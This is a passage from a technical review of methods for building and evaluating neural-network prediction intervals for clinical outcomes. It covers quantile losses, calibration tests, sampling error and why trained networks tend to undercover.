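Comparisons between normal and quantile networks do not show that either is clearly better. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested 95% intervals on eight standard data sets and kept only models whose coverage on validation data was between 92.5% and 97.5%. Of the six methods, only simultaneous quantile regression and the normal network produced such models for every data set. The quantile intervals were narrower than the normal network's on five data sets, wider on two and equal on one. However, their test coverage was lower on four data sets and never higher, so lower coverage may explain some of the reduction in width.

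Kivaranovic and colleagues compared the two methods on real data covering bike rentals, road traffic, house prices and 12,611 hand X-rays, from which the network predicted the patient's age. The normal network's intervals were considerably wider than the best alternatives and tended to cover too many outcomes, while the uncorrected quantile network's intervals covered too few. The normal network did well on simulated data with normal noise. It therefore seems a reasonable choice for small data sets with roughly bell-shaped outcomes, while the quantile loss seems better for skewed outcomes when there are enough patients to estimate the tails.

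### Optimizing width and coverage directly

Another approach is to put width and coverage into the loss itself. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, start from the principle that intervals should be as narrow as possible while containing the required share of outcomes. The final version of *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) gives this loss for a batch of n patients:

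average width of the intervals that contain their outcome + w · n/(α(1 − α)) · max(0, (1 − α) − coverage)²

The developer chooses the weight w. The first term leaves out intervals that miss the outcome, because narrowing them further would be pointless. The second term is zero when coverage in the batch reaches the nominal level, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Its form comes from treating the number of covered outcomes as approximately normal, which requires that misses be independent and that batches contain more than about 50 patients.

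Gradient descent cannot minimize this loss as it stands. Moving a boundary slightly usually leaves the number of covered outcomes unchanged, so the gradient reflects only the width, and the intervals keep shrinking. Pearce and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a steep S-shaped curve, which counts outcomes near a boundary as partly covered and so gives the coverage term a usable gradient.

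On ten data sets, their 95% intervals were on average 11.6% narrower than those from sets of normal networks. Coverage fell short on three of the ten, at 92% to 94%. Training was also fragile and took two to ten times as many epochs. Other researchers had similar trouble. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz could not find a model with acceptable validation coverage on three of their eight data sets, and Kivaranovic and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to its settings.

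More fundamentally, the loss rewards only marginal coverage, the share of outcomes covered across all patients, so it can favour intervals that too often miss patients with variable outcomes. In a simulation by Kivaranovic and colleagues, where the spread of outcomes grew with the inputs, the method's intervals covered too many outcomes where the spread was small and too few where it was large. In medicine, a reliable interval often matters most for the patients whose outcomes vary most.

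### Relaxed quantile regression

The standard quantile method puts α/2 of outcomes beyond each end of the interval. This makes the interval wider than necessary when outcomes are skewed. Suppose lengths of hospital stay follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 days. The standard 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 15.0 days, but the interval from 0 to 11.5 days also contains 90% of stays and is 22% narrower.

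Pouplin and colleagues designed a loss that fixes the coverage without fixing the split. Write l and u for the two boundaries, c for the desired coverage, and κ for (y − l)(y − u), which is positive when the outcome is outside the interval and negative when it is inside. The loss is:

- cκ if the outcome is outside
- (1 − c)|κ| if the outcome is inside

To see why this gives the right coverage, let I equal 1 when the outcome Y is inside the interval and 0 otherwise. At the minimum, the slopes of the expected loss with respect to l and u are both zero, so E[(Y − u)(c − I)] = 0 and E[(Y − l)(c − I)] = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (u − l)(c − P(inside)) = 0. The coverage must therefore equal c unless the interval has zero width.

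Many intervals have the right coverage, so Pouplin and colleagues add a penalty of λ(u − l)²/2 to favour narrow ones. The penalty lowers coverage by 2λ, so they train for a coverage of c + 2λ to compensate. The method's advantage depends on this penalty. In a test with skewed simulated outcomes and 80% intervals, the average width was 1.61 for standard quantile regression, 1.72 for the relaxed loss without the penalty and 1.50 with it.

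On the 12 data sets mentioned above, with 90% intervals, the results were:

| Method | Data sets with coverage within 2.5 points of 90% | Average distance from 90%, in points | Data sets with the narrowest intervals, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, with width penalty | 12 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Standard quantile regression | 12 | 1.45 | 8 |
| Direct loss of Pearce and colleagues | 11 | 2.88 | 0 |

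The relaxed method performs only slightly better than standard quantile regression, and one drawback is that it is less resistant to outliers. Its gradient grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval, so large misses have more influence.

The other drawback is that the boundaries can no longer be interpreted individually. In the hospital example, no patients fall below the narrower interval's lower boundary, and 10% stay longer than its upper boundary, twice as many as with the standard interval. A ward that uses the upper boundary to plan beds would run short twice as often. For clinical outcomes that are more dangerous in one direction, the standard split is easier to interpret and probably safer.

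### Adding epistemic uncertainty

The quantile loss captures aleatoric uncertainty, but it does not train the network to widen the interval for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose outputs are proportional to its single input. Trained only on cases with an input of 1, it learns an upper boundary of 0.9. For an input of 2, it predicts an upper boundary of 1.8, although it was trained on no such cases. The direct and relaxed losses have the same weakness, as does a single normal network.

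A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that differ in their random starting weights. Their predictions tend to vary more where training data are sparse. Pearce and colleagues set the upper boundary at the average of the networks' upper boundaries plus 1.96 times their standard deviation, and the lower boundary at the average of the lower boundaries minus 1.96 times theirs. If five networks put a patient's upper boundary at 150, 154, 158, 162 and 166 mmHg, the average is 158, the standard deviation is 6.3 and the ensemble's upper boundary is about 170. The multiple of 1.96 is a convention and does not guarantee that the interval has the nominal coverage.

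Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz estimate noise in the data separately from uncertainty due to limited training data. In addition to the model that produces the interval, they train a set of small functions to output zero for all training cases, so a value far from zero signals an unfamiliar input. A clinic could treat such a value as a warning not to rely on the interval, but the value does not show how much wider the interval should be.

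CLEAR, the method of Azizi and colleagues, combines the two in one interval and lets the data determine their weights:

prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width)

Quantile regression gives the aleatoric widths, and disagreement within an ensemble gives the epistemic widths. Each can differ above and below the prediction. For each of more than 4,000 candidate values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, the program finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss.

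Azizi and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 17 mostly non-medical data sets, using decision trees and additive models in the main experiments. On average, intervals from quantile regression alone were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, and those from the ensemble alone were 17.5% wider. A version of CLEAR with neural networks reduced average width by 13.4% compared with simultaneous quantile regression alone and by 28.6% compared with an ensemble alone.

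Much of CLEAR's gain over quantile regression in the main experiments came from fitting the quantiles to the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and a separate point prediction, instead of to the outcomes themselves. A crude fit to the residuals at worst gives a roughly constant margin around the point prediction, while a crude fit to the outcomes can make the interval's boundaries badly wrong. When Azizi and colleagues also fitted the quantile baseline to residuals, its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's, although its quantile loss was still 9.4% higher. Fitting residuals is easy to add to any quantile network and seems worth trying first.

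The epistemic term matters most for unusual patients. In simulations, intervals from residual quantiles had good coverage where data were dense but undercovered where they were sparse, while CLEAR stayed close to the target in both. The weights are harder to interpret. On house price data, CLEAR's ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width was 0.03 when the model had two inputs and 250 when it had all 80 inputs but only a fifth of the training data. An increase is plausible, but the 250 came from the highest value of γ₂/γ₁ that the search allowed, so it is not a reliable measurement. Azizi and colleagues also warn that the two weights could overfit with fewer than 150 calibration cases, the number in their smallest data set.

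### Censored survival times

Patients whose follow-up ends before they die have censored survival times. Leaving these patients out, or treating their last contact as a death, would make survival look shorter than it is.

*Deep Learning for Quantile Regression under Right Censoring* (Jia and Jeong, 2021) describes DeepQuantreg, a method that handles censoring by weighting the quantile loss. A patient who died at time t gets the weight 1/G(t), where G(t) is the estimated probability of remaining uncensored up to t. If half of patients would still be under observation at three years, a death at three years counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar death that the study would have missed. Censored patients get a weight of zero and contribute only to the estimate of G.

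The basic version assumes that censoring does not depend on the patient's inputs. This is reasonable when a trial ends on a fixed date, but not when sicker patients are more likely to drop out. G then has to depend on the inputs, for example through a separate survival model for the censoring times.

Jia and Jeong also smooth the sharp corner of the quantile loss at zero, although this made little difference to their results. Their paper prints the quadratic term as u²/ξ, but it should be u²/(2ξ), because otherwise the function jumps where its curved and straight parts meet.

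The method was tested on two breast cancer data sets, one with 144 patients and 67% censoring and the other with 1,884 patients and 42% censoring. On the larger set, its average quantile loss for the median was 0.33, compared with 2.45 for linear quantile regression and 2.31 for a smooth nonlinear version.

These results provide little evidence about prediction intervals. In the larger data set, the network's squared error against the observed log survival times was 0.779 at τ = 0.25, 0.781 at τ = 0.5 and 0.780 at τ = 0.75, whereas for linear quantile regression it rose from 0.794 to 1.848. Predictions of different quantiles should have different squared errors, so the network may have been predicting nearly the same time at all three levels. If so, an interval built from these predictions would be far too narrow. Jia and Jeong do not build intervals from pairs of quantiles or report coverage.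 They build prediction intervals by repeating the median prediction with random parts of the network switched off. These intervals show how stable the prediction is, not how much survival varies between patients.

A developer could apply the same weights to outputs at 0.05 and 0.95, but the upper boundary may be impossible to estimate. If 40% of similar patients are still alive at the end of the longest follow-up, the data show only that survival quantiles above 0.6 lie beyond that time. Reporting only a lower boundary, such as the time that 95% of similar patients survive, would then be more honest than reporting an interval with an extrapolated upper end.

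## Measuring whether the intervals are calibrated

Predicted quantiles are calibrated if, at every level τ, a fraction τ of new outcomes fall at or below the predicted τ-quantile. The developer needs a separate test set to check this. The training data are unsuitable because a large network can fit its quantiles to the outcomes in them. Data used to decide when to stop training, or how much to correct the intervals, are also unsuitable.

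### The test procedure

The developer divides the data before training begins. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) used 65% of each of its 57 data sets for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. With medical data, all of a patient's records must also go into the same set. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (Kong, 2026) followed this rule for 205 lesions from 129 patients, assigning 84 patients to model development, 19 to calibration and 26 to testing.

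The test itself has four steps:

1. Fix the network, the stopping rule and any correction before looking at the test outcomes.
2. Predict every quantile for each test patient, with and without the correction.
3. Record the width of each interval and whether the outcome falls below, inside or above it.
4. Calculate coverage at several nominal levels, the misses at each end, the distribution of widths and the average interval score.

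If a developer changes the network because its intervals had poor coverage on the test patients, those patients have become part of the development data. An unbiased estimate of the changed network's coverage then requires new patients.

### Reliability curves and misses at each end

A reliability curve plots the share of test outcomes at or below each predicted quantile against its level τ. For calibrated predictions, the curve follows the diagonal. Here are invented results for two blood pressure networks:

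| Level τ | Outcomes at or below the quantile, network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 91% |

Network A's intervals are too narrow. Its 90% interval covers only 82% of outcomes, because 91% fall below the upper boundary and 9% fall below the lower one. Its 50% interval, between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, covers 42%. Network B's intervals cover 90% and 50% of outcomes, as intended, but all their boundaries are too low. 
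Of its patients, 1% have a reading below the 90% interval and 9% have one above it, when each should be 5%. A clinic that uses the upper boundary to rule out dangerously high pressure would be wrong nearly twice as often as it expected. Coverage alone does not show this error, so a report should give the percentages of outcomes below and above each interval separately.

Some papers plot the coverage of central intervals against the nominal level instead. Network B's curve would then be perfect at both levels in the table. This plot does show whether intervals are too wide or too narrow, and it is most informative when it covers several levels. After correction, the 95% intervals from one of Kong's networks covered all 38 test lesions. If the lesions were independent and the true coverage were 95%, this would happen about 14% of the time. But the same network's 80% intervals covered about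 36 of the 38, which would happen only about 1% of the time if their true coverage were 80%. The 80% level gives much clearer evidence that the intervals were too wide. They were wide partly by design, because Kong's correction used the largest error from each calibration patient.

The calibration error is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal. In the table it is 3.2 percentage points for network A and 8 for network B. It does not distinguish between intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are too wide. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) found an error of 9 points for one network and 12 for a simpler linear model, neither trained with the quantile loss. The network's intervals were too narrow and the linear model's were too wide, which would have very different consequences for a patient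 at risk of low blood sugar.

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error above zero on a finite test set. This error averages about 2.2 points with 200 independent patients and about 5 with 38. Kong's four methods had errors of 7.1, 7.3, 9.8 and 11.3 points before correction, so the two lowest could easily be due to chance. Dheur and Ben Taieb allowed for this by simulating the errors of a perfectly calibrated model and drawing bands around the diagonal to show where a calibrated model's curve would usually lie. They concluded that networks were miscalibrated on many of the 57 data sets, but how many is unclear, because they report a p-value of zero for most data sets, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the test rejected calibration for only 11.

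### Width and the interval that ignores the patient

An infinitely wide interval has full coverage but is useless. Giving every patient the same interval is a less obvious failure. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a next reading below 104 mmHg and 5% have one above 168 mmHg. Giving every patient the interval 104 to 168 mmHg achieves 90% marginal coverage, and doing the same at other levels produces a perfect reliability curve, but the clinician learns nothing about the individual patient.

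This interval is a useful baseline, because a network that does not beat its interval score has not learned anything worth reporting. The developer should also report how the widths vary, for example by giving their median and 10th and 90th percentiles in mmHg. If nearly all patients get the same width, the network is in effect putting the same margin around every point prediction.

It helps to check whether wider intervals go with larger errors, because widths can vary without being informative. Kong calculated the rank correlation between width and error, which is 1 if they put patients in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.00 for one method, 0.04 for another and 0.22 for a third, even though all three covered about 95% of lesions or more. Even correct intervals would not give a correlation of 1, because a patient with a wide interval can still have an outcome near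 the prediction. But values near zero suggest that a clinician could not use the widths to decide which predictions to trust.

Intervals can be bad even when their coverage and average width both look good, as the earlier comparison of steady and variable groups showed. Azizi and colleagues give a more extreme version with 50% intervals, in which the variable group gets intervals of zero width and the average width falls by a third while marginal coverage stays the same. The interval score reveals the problem in both cases.

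The score has the opposite weakness, since a single number cannot show what went wrong. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits an average loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the loss from giving every patient the best single boundary. Miscalibration is how much the loss falls when the predictions are recalibrated on the test data, and discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated loss is than the loss from the single boundary. Suppose a network's upper boundary has an average quantile loss of 1.9, which recalibration would reduce to 1.7, and the best single boundary has a loss of 2.6. Miscalibration is then 0.2 and discrimination is 0.9. For the single boundary itself, both are zero.

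The same paper draws a reliability diagram for one quantile level, with the predicted boundary on one axis and the recalibrated boundary on the other. For blood pressure, the diagram could show that a network's upper boundaries are right near 140 mmHg but 10 mmHg too low near 170 mmHg. The curve across levels would not show this because it averages over all patients.

### Does the quantile loss favour narrow intervals?

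Sharpness is the narrowness of a model's predictions. Forecasters commonly aim for calibration first and then make the predictions as sharp as possible. In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) argue that the quantile loss departs from this principle because it combines calibration and sharpness in one number, with a balance that the developer cannot adjust. In a very flexible network, that balance can heavily favour sharpness.

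They prove that for any quantile predictions that are calibrated on a finite data set, other predictions exist with a lower quantile loss at every level and worse calibration. They do this by changing the prediction for a single patient. Suppose 10 of 200 patients have readings above their predicted 0.95 quantile, which is the correct 5%, and one of those readings is 12 mmHg above it. That patient contributes 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 to the total loss. Moving the patient's predicted quantile to 1 mmHg above the reading reduces the contribution to 0.05, but 95.5% of readings are then below their predicted quantiles instead of 95%. Doing this for every patient, at both ends of the interval, leads to the overfitting described earlier.

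Chung and colleagues also show the effect during training. They took a standard house-price data set and replaced the outcomes with a network's predictions plus noise of a known size. They then trained a new network on this data with the quantile loss. Its test loss kept falling while its calibration got worse. At the point where validation would have stopped the training, its predicted spread was narrower than that of the true noise.

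Two common remedies for overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not reliably improve calibration. The best-calibrated version improved it on three of eight data sets and worsened it on five. These networks took the quantile level τ as an input, so smoothing them also drew the predicted quantiles closer together. This explanation does not apply in the same way to a network with a fixed output for each quantile.

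#### The alternative objectives

The main alternative separates calibration from sharpness. For each level τ, its calibration term is:

- the average distance by which outcomes exceed the boundary, if fewer than τ of them lie at or below it
- the average distance by which outcomes fall short of the boundary, if more than τ of them lie at or below it
- zero, if the share is exactly τ

Both averages are taken over all patients, with zeros for those on the other side. The full loss is (1 − λ) times the calibration term plus λ times the width between the quantiles at τ and 1 − τ. The loss includes the width only when the interval covers more outcomes than it should. The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero is risky because the interval that is the same for every patient also makes the calibration term zero.

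A second proposal trains on the interval score for randomly chosen values of α. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two quantile losses, so this only gives more weight to the outer quantiles. The losses for a 90% interval count five times as much as those for a 50% interval. For a network that predicts only a 90% interval, the two objectives differ only by a constant factor, and the proof above applies to both.

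Chung and colleagues also propose a method that needs no special loss. It fits a point prediction, groups the residuals of cases with similar inputs, computes the quantiles of each group, and trains any model to predict them. It works poorly with many input variables, because few cases are similar on all of them. They also suggest sorting the training cases by one input variable at a time and forming batches from neighbours, so that each training step has to fit a particular kind of case. This improved the calibration of ordinary quantile networks on seven of eight data sets.

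#### The results and the case for the plain loss

The largest experiment predicted ten measurements of the plasma in a fusion reactor from 468 inputs, with 100,000 training cases. Averages over the ten measurements are:

| Training objective | Calibration error, in points | Width of 95% interval, relative to the plain loss | Quantile loss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile loss | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.101 | 1.38 |
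| Interval score | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.107 | 1.20 |
| Calibration plus width | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.107 | 1.43 |

Each objective did best on the measure closest to what it optimizes. The plain loss gave the sharpest intervals and the lowest quantile loss on all ten measurements, and the interval score gave the lowest interval score on all ten. The separate calibration term gave the best calibration on six of the ten. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objectives, because only the two alternatives to the plain loss used the batches of neighbouring cases.

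On eight smaller data sets, the plain loss had an average calibration error of 7.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the method based on similar cases. Errors were larger for intervals because the errors at the two ends can add up. On concrete-strength data, the average error was 9.3 points for single quantiles and 18.6 points for the coverage of central intervals.

These errors are serious, but they do not show that the quantile loss is the wrong loss to minimize. The method based on similar cases also had a lower quantile loss on test data for seven of the eight data sets, so choosing between the two methods by held-out quantile loss would have selected the better-calibrated one nearly every time. The networks had failed to minimize the expected loss, which suggests overfitting. With unlimited data, the quantile loss is smallest at the true conditional quantiles, whereas the calibration term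 is equally small for population quantiles that are the same for every patient.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair after training than poor discrimination. Dheur and Ben Taieb compared corrections applied after training with changes to the loss, including one proposed by Chung and colleagues. The corrections gave the best calibration, while the changed losses offered a good compromise between calibration and sharpness. When Chung and colleagues corrected their interval-score networks, calibration improved on all eight data sets. The intervals became wider on six, but the quantile loss fell on six and stayed the same on two. For most medical models, training with the plain loss and then correcting the intervals seems a better starting point than a new objective with another setting to tune. But none of these data sets involved clinical predictions for patients.

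### Sampling error

Measured coverage is a proportion, so with true coverage c and n independent test patients its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a true coverage of 90%, this gives:

| Independent test patients | 95% range of measured coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 | 90% ± 8.3 points |
| 200 | 90% ± 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 90% ± 1.9 points |
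| 3,500 | 90% ± 1.0 point |

A measured coverage of 87% in 200 patients is compatible with a true coverage of 90%, but also with 82%. The misses at each end are even harder to measure. If 5% of outcomes should fall above the interval, we expect about ten such misses in 200 patients, and the measured share can easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

The formula is inaccurate for very small groups, where an exact binomial calculation is better. One of Kong's methods covered 16 of 17 lesions in the chest and 7 of 8 in a mixed group of other sites. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the true coverage are 71% to almost 100% in the chest group and 47% to almost 100% in the mixed group. These results cannot show whether the method works equally well in both groups.

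Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that at least one will show low coverage by chance. If a developer tests ten separate subgroups of 50 patients and the true coverage is 90% in all of them, the lowest measured coverage will average about 83%. A poor result in one of the ten is therefore a reason to collect more data on that subgroup, but it doesn't prove that the intervals are miscalibrated there.

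Chung and colleagues try to measure the worst case by drawing 20 random groups of each size from the test set and reporting the highest calibration error among them. But random groups do not differ systematically in age, diagnosis or anything else, so the result depends only on overall calibration and chance. Intervals that ignore patients' characteristics would do well on this test if they were calibrated overall. Checking conditional coverage requires groups defined by those characteristics, preferably chosen before the developer sees the results.

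#### Repeated measurements

Several measurements from one patient are less informative than the same number from different patients. If the network underestimates how much a patient's pressure varies, it will probably do so at every visit, so the misses come in clusters. With m measurements per patient and a correlation r between misses in the same patient, n measurements are worth about this many independent ones:

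n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 200 readings come from 20 patients, ten each, and readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information about coverage as 54 independent readings. For a true coverage of 90%, the 95% range for measured coverage widens from 4.2 percentage points either way to 8. If the correlation were 1, the 200 readings would give only as much information as 20 independent ones.

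The difference can be very large with wearable sensors. Tan and McBeth used readings taken every five minutes for at least two weeks from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, and kept the last 20% of each person's data for testing. That gives at least 20,000 test readings. If these were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.4 points either way. With only 25 independent observations, it would be about 12 points either way. The true figure lies between the two and depends on how strongly the misses cluster.

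The developer can use a patient-level bootstrap to estimate the sampling error without knowing the correlation. This involves drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's measurements together, recalculating coverage, and repeating the process thousands of times. Kong did this 5,000 times with the 26 test patients. Kong also reported the share of patients whose lesions all fell inside their intervals. For one method this was 92%, compared with 95% of individual lesions.

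### Checklist for a published coverage claim

- **Test patients.** Check that they played no part in training, stopping, choosing the model or correcting the intervals. Tan and McBeth split each person's data by time, so the test readings came from people whose earlier readings were in the training data. Their results apply to later readings from known patients, not to new patients.
- **Correction.** Find out whether the coverage is from before or after any correction. Good corrected coverage is weak evidence that the network itself predicts the quantiles well.
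- **Nominal levels.** Look for coverage at more than one level. Coverage well above the nominal level means that the intervals are too wide, so 100% is not a success for a 90% interval.
- **Misses at each end.** Compare the shares below and above with α/2, particularly at the end that matters more clinically.
- **Width.** Look for widths in clinical units, how they vary between patients, and an interval score next to that of a single interval for everyone.
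- **Number of patients.** Work out the sampling error from the number of patients, not readings, scans or pixels. Repeated training runs do not add patients either. Kong trained each network ten times but still counted 38 test lesions, not 380.
- **Subgroups.** Look for the number covered and the total in each group, and whether the developers chose the groups in advance. A percentage without a total is not enough to judge coverage in a small group.

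## Why trained networks give intervals that are too narrow

Overfitting in very flexible networks is only one reason why intervals cover too few new outcomes. Bai and colleagues' theorem gives the size of the shortfall for a correctly specified linear model.

### The theorem for linear models

The theorem assumes d normally distributed inputs, n training cases, and an outcome that is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The noise can have any smooth distribution, as long as it is the same for every case. The model is linear with an intercept, and it minimizes the quantile loss at a level τ above 0.5 without regularization, meaning without any extra term or rule that discourages complicated fits. The share of new outcomes at or below the fitted boundary is then about

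τ − (τ − 1/2) · d/n

With τ = 0.9 and ten training cases per input variable, d/n is 0.1 and coverage is about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. About 14% of new outcomes therefore exceed the predicted quantile, instead of the intended 10%.

The formula is an approximation for when d and n are large and d/n is small. In simulations with 100 inputs, it was accurate for almost all values of d/n up to 0.5 at τ = 0.8, but only for small values at τ = 0.9 and 0.95.

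The same result holds in reverse for lower boundaries, so an interval loses coverage at both ends. At d/n = 0.1, 90.5% of outcomes fall below the upper boundary of a 90% interval instead of 95%, and 9.5% fall below the lower boundary instead of 5%, so the interval contains 81% of outcomes. In general, an interval with a nominal level of 1 − α covers about (1 − α)(1 − d/n) of outcomes. For a linear model with d = 20 inputs, a 90% interval would cover about 81% of outcomes with n = 200 training patients, 86% with 500 and 89% with 2,000.

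Classical theory did not reveal this bias because it keeps the number of inputs fixed while the number of patients grows without limit, so d/n shrinks to zero. Checking coverage on the training patients would not reveal it either, because Koenker's result implies that the share of training outcomes below a fitted linear boundary stays close to τ however poorly the boundary fits new patients.

### Why errors in the coefficients reduce coverage

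A fitted linear boundary can be wrong in its intercept or in its coefficients. An error in the intercept moves every patient's boundary by the same amount. With normal noise, this error makes the fitted upper boundary too low, but with some other noise distributions it makes the boundary too high. Errors in the coefficients make the boundary too high for some patients and too low for others, and Bai and colleagues identify these coefficient errors as the main source of undercoverage.

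Suppose blood pressure readings are normally distributed around each patient's average with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. A model estimates the 0.95 quantile, but its boundary is too high for half of the patients and too low for the other half by the same amount:

| Error in the boundary | Coverage where it is too high | Coverage where it is too low | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
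| 6 mmHg | 98.0% | 89.3% | 93.6% |
| 12 mmHg | 99.3% | 80.1% | 89.7% |

Errors in the upper boundary that cancel out in mmHg still reduce coverage on average, because outcomes become sparser further into the tail. Raising the boundary by 6 mmHg includes another 3.0% of outcomes, while lowering it by 6 mmHg excludes 5.7%. Doubling the error makes the average loss of coverage about four times as large. At the median of a bell-shaped distribution, equal errors in either direction would change coverage by equal amounts, so the formula gives no bias at τ = 0.5.

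A second theorem extends this argument to cases where the spread of outcomes varies between patients, but it requires τ above 3/4, symmetric noise with a single peak, a correct intercept and small errors in the coefficients. Under these conditions, the loss of coverage is at least proportional to the squared error in the coefficients. This error is typically of the order of d/n, which explains why the ratio appears in the first formula.

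Intervals can therefore contain too few outcomes without being too narrow on average. The average boundary is correct in every row of the table, so checking the average width would not reveal the problem. Overfitting in very flexible models also narrows the intervals.

The extreme case is a linear model with far more inputs than training cases. Gradient descent starting from zero coefficients then fits every training outcome exactly. If the noise is symmetric, about half of new outcomes fall below the fitted function, whatever τ is. The lower and upper boundaries would be identical, so the interval would have zero width for every patient.

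### Experiments on six data sets

Bai and colleagues also trained a linear model and two neural networks on each of six real data sets, covering crime in communities (Community), bike rentals (Bike), school achievement (Star) and three panels of a US medical expenditure survey (MEPS). Both networks had two hidden layers, with 64 units per layer in one and 512 in the other. In a fourth model, they trained only the last layer of the wider network.

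Each model estimated only the upper 0.9 quantile, so the nominal 90% below is the share of outcomes under one boundary, not the coverage of a two-sided interval. The figures are averages over eight random splits into training and test data:

| Data set | Inputs | Training cases | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
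| Bike | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Star | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| MEPS_19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS_20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
| MEPS_21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

The linear results are consistent with the theorem. Community has about 16 training cases per input, for which the formula predicts 87.5% coverage. Measured coverage was 88.6%, and it varied by about 1.5 points between splits. On the other data sets, the predicted drop in coverage is less than one point. With smaller training sets from MEPS_20, the linear model undercovered once d/n reached 0.1. The undercoverage was about the same with real outcomes as with artificial ones generated from a linear model, so it was not due to the model having the wrong form.

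Networks lost far more coverage, and the wider network did worse on every data set. On the Community data set, 37% of outcomes exceeded a boundary that only 10% should exceed. At τ = 0.95, 74.4% of outcomes fell below the same network's boundary, when 95% should have. If a lower boundary were equally inaccurate, a 90% interval would contain only about 49% of outcomes.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much coverage a network will lose, so the formula would not predict these losses even if d were the number of weights instead of the number of inputs. The wider network has a similar number of weights per training case on both datasets, about 31 on Bike and 27 on MEPS_21, but it covered 87.7% of outcomes on Bike and only 73.1% on MEPS_21.

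Training only the last layer brought coverage back to between 87.9% and 89.6%. The last layer is a linear model with 512 inputs, for which the theorem's formula would give only about 77% on Community. A plausible explanation for the higher coverage is that many of the 512 inputs are nearly redundant, and that training ended before the model could exploit the small differences between them. However, freezing the hidden layers may make the predicted boundaries less informative, because the network cannot adapt those layers. The experiments measured only coverage, so they cannot show whether this happened.

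The theorems apply only to linear quantile functions. The networks were trained for 1,500 epochs without regularization or early stopping. Most developers would stop much sooner, so 63% is probably closer to a worst case than to what a carefully trained network would achieve.

### Later evidence

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, extended the theory to larger values of d/n and to linear models with regularization. In their simulations with 300 training cases and τ = 0.9, coverage was accurate with one input and visibly too low with 15 or 30. With 90 inputs, more than 20% of outcomes exceeded the boundary, where the formula of Bai and colleagues predicts 22%. Gibbs and colleagues also found that two-sided 90% intervals from ordinary linear quantile regression undercovered more as they added inputs, using crime and news-article data.

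This theory still does not cover networks with trained hidden layers, so the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments. In one of the largest, *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared models on 81 data sets with numerical outcomes. They trained RealMLP, a network for tabular data, on the average quantile loss at 199 levels and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Its intervals still generally undercovered, both with the default settings and with the best of 50 configurations.

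Choosing among the 50 configurations reduced the network's median quantile loss by about 21% but hardly changed its coverage error. The benchmark adds the coverage error across all test cases to the error in a poorly covered subgroup, and the median of this sum fell only from 11.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

Models other than neural networks can also undercover. In the same benchmark, XGBoost, which builds predictions from many small decision trees, undercovered severely when trained on the quantile loss. Its intervals were the widest of all, so their boundaries were evidently in the wrong places.

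Pre-trained networks for tabular data did much better. Seven of them, including TabICLv2, generally came close to 90% coverage without correction, and their median combined errors were between 5 and 6 points. These models keep their weights fixed and receive the training cases as inputs, so they skip the step in which an ordinary network overfits its weights to a new data set. This may explain the result. The test used at most about 5,000 training cases per data set, a realistic size for many clinical studies, so a pre-trained model seems worth including in a comparison.

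Other designs trained from scratch do not seem to avoid the problem. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks for data in which cases are linked. Simultaneous quantile regression fell short of the requested coverage on most data sets. Relaxed quantile regression often fell far short too, and requesting higher coverage barely changed the coverage it achieved.

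### What early stopping and weight decay change

Early stopping limits how closely the network fits its interval bounds to individual training outcomes. It should therefore prevent the worst undercoverage seen in Bai and colleagues' experiments. It does not guarantee nominal coverage, because developers usually stop training when held-out loss is lowest rather than when coverage is closest to the nominal level.

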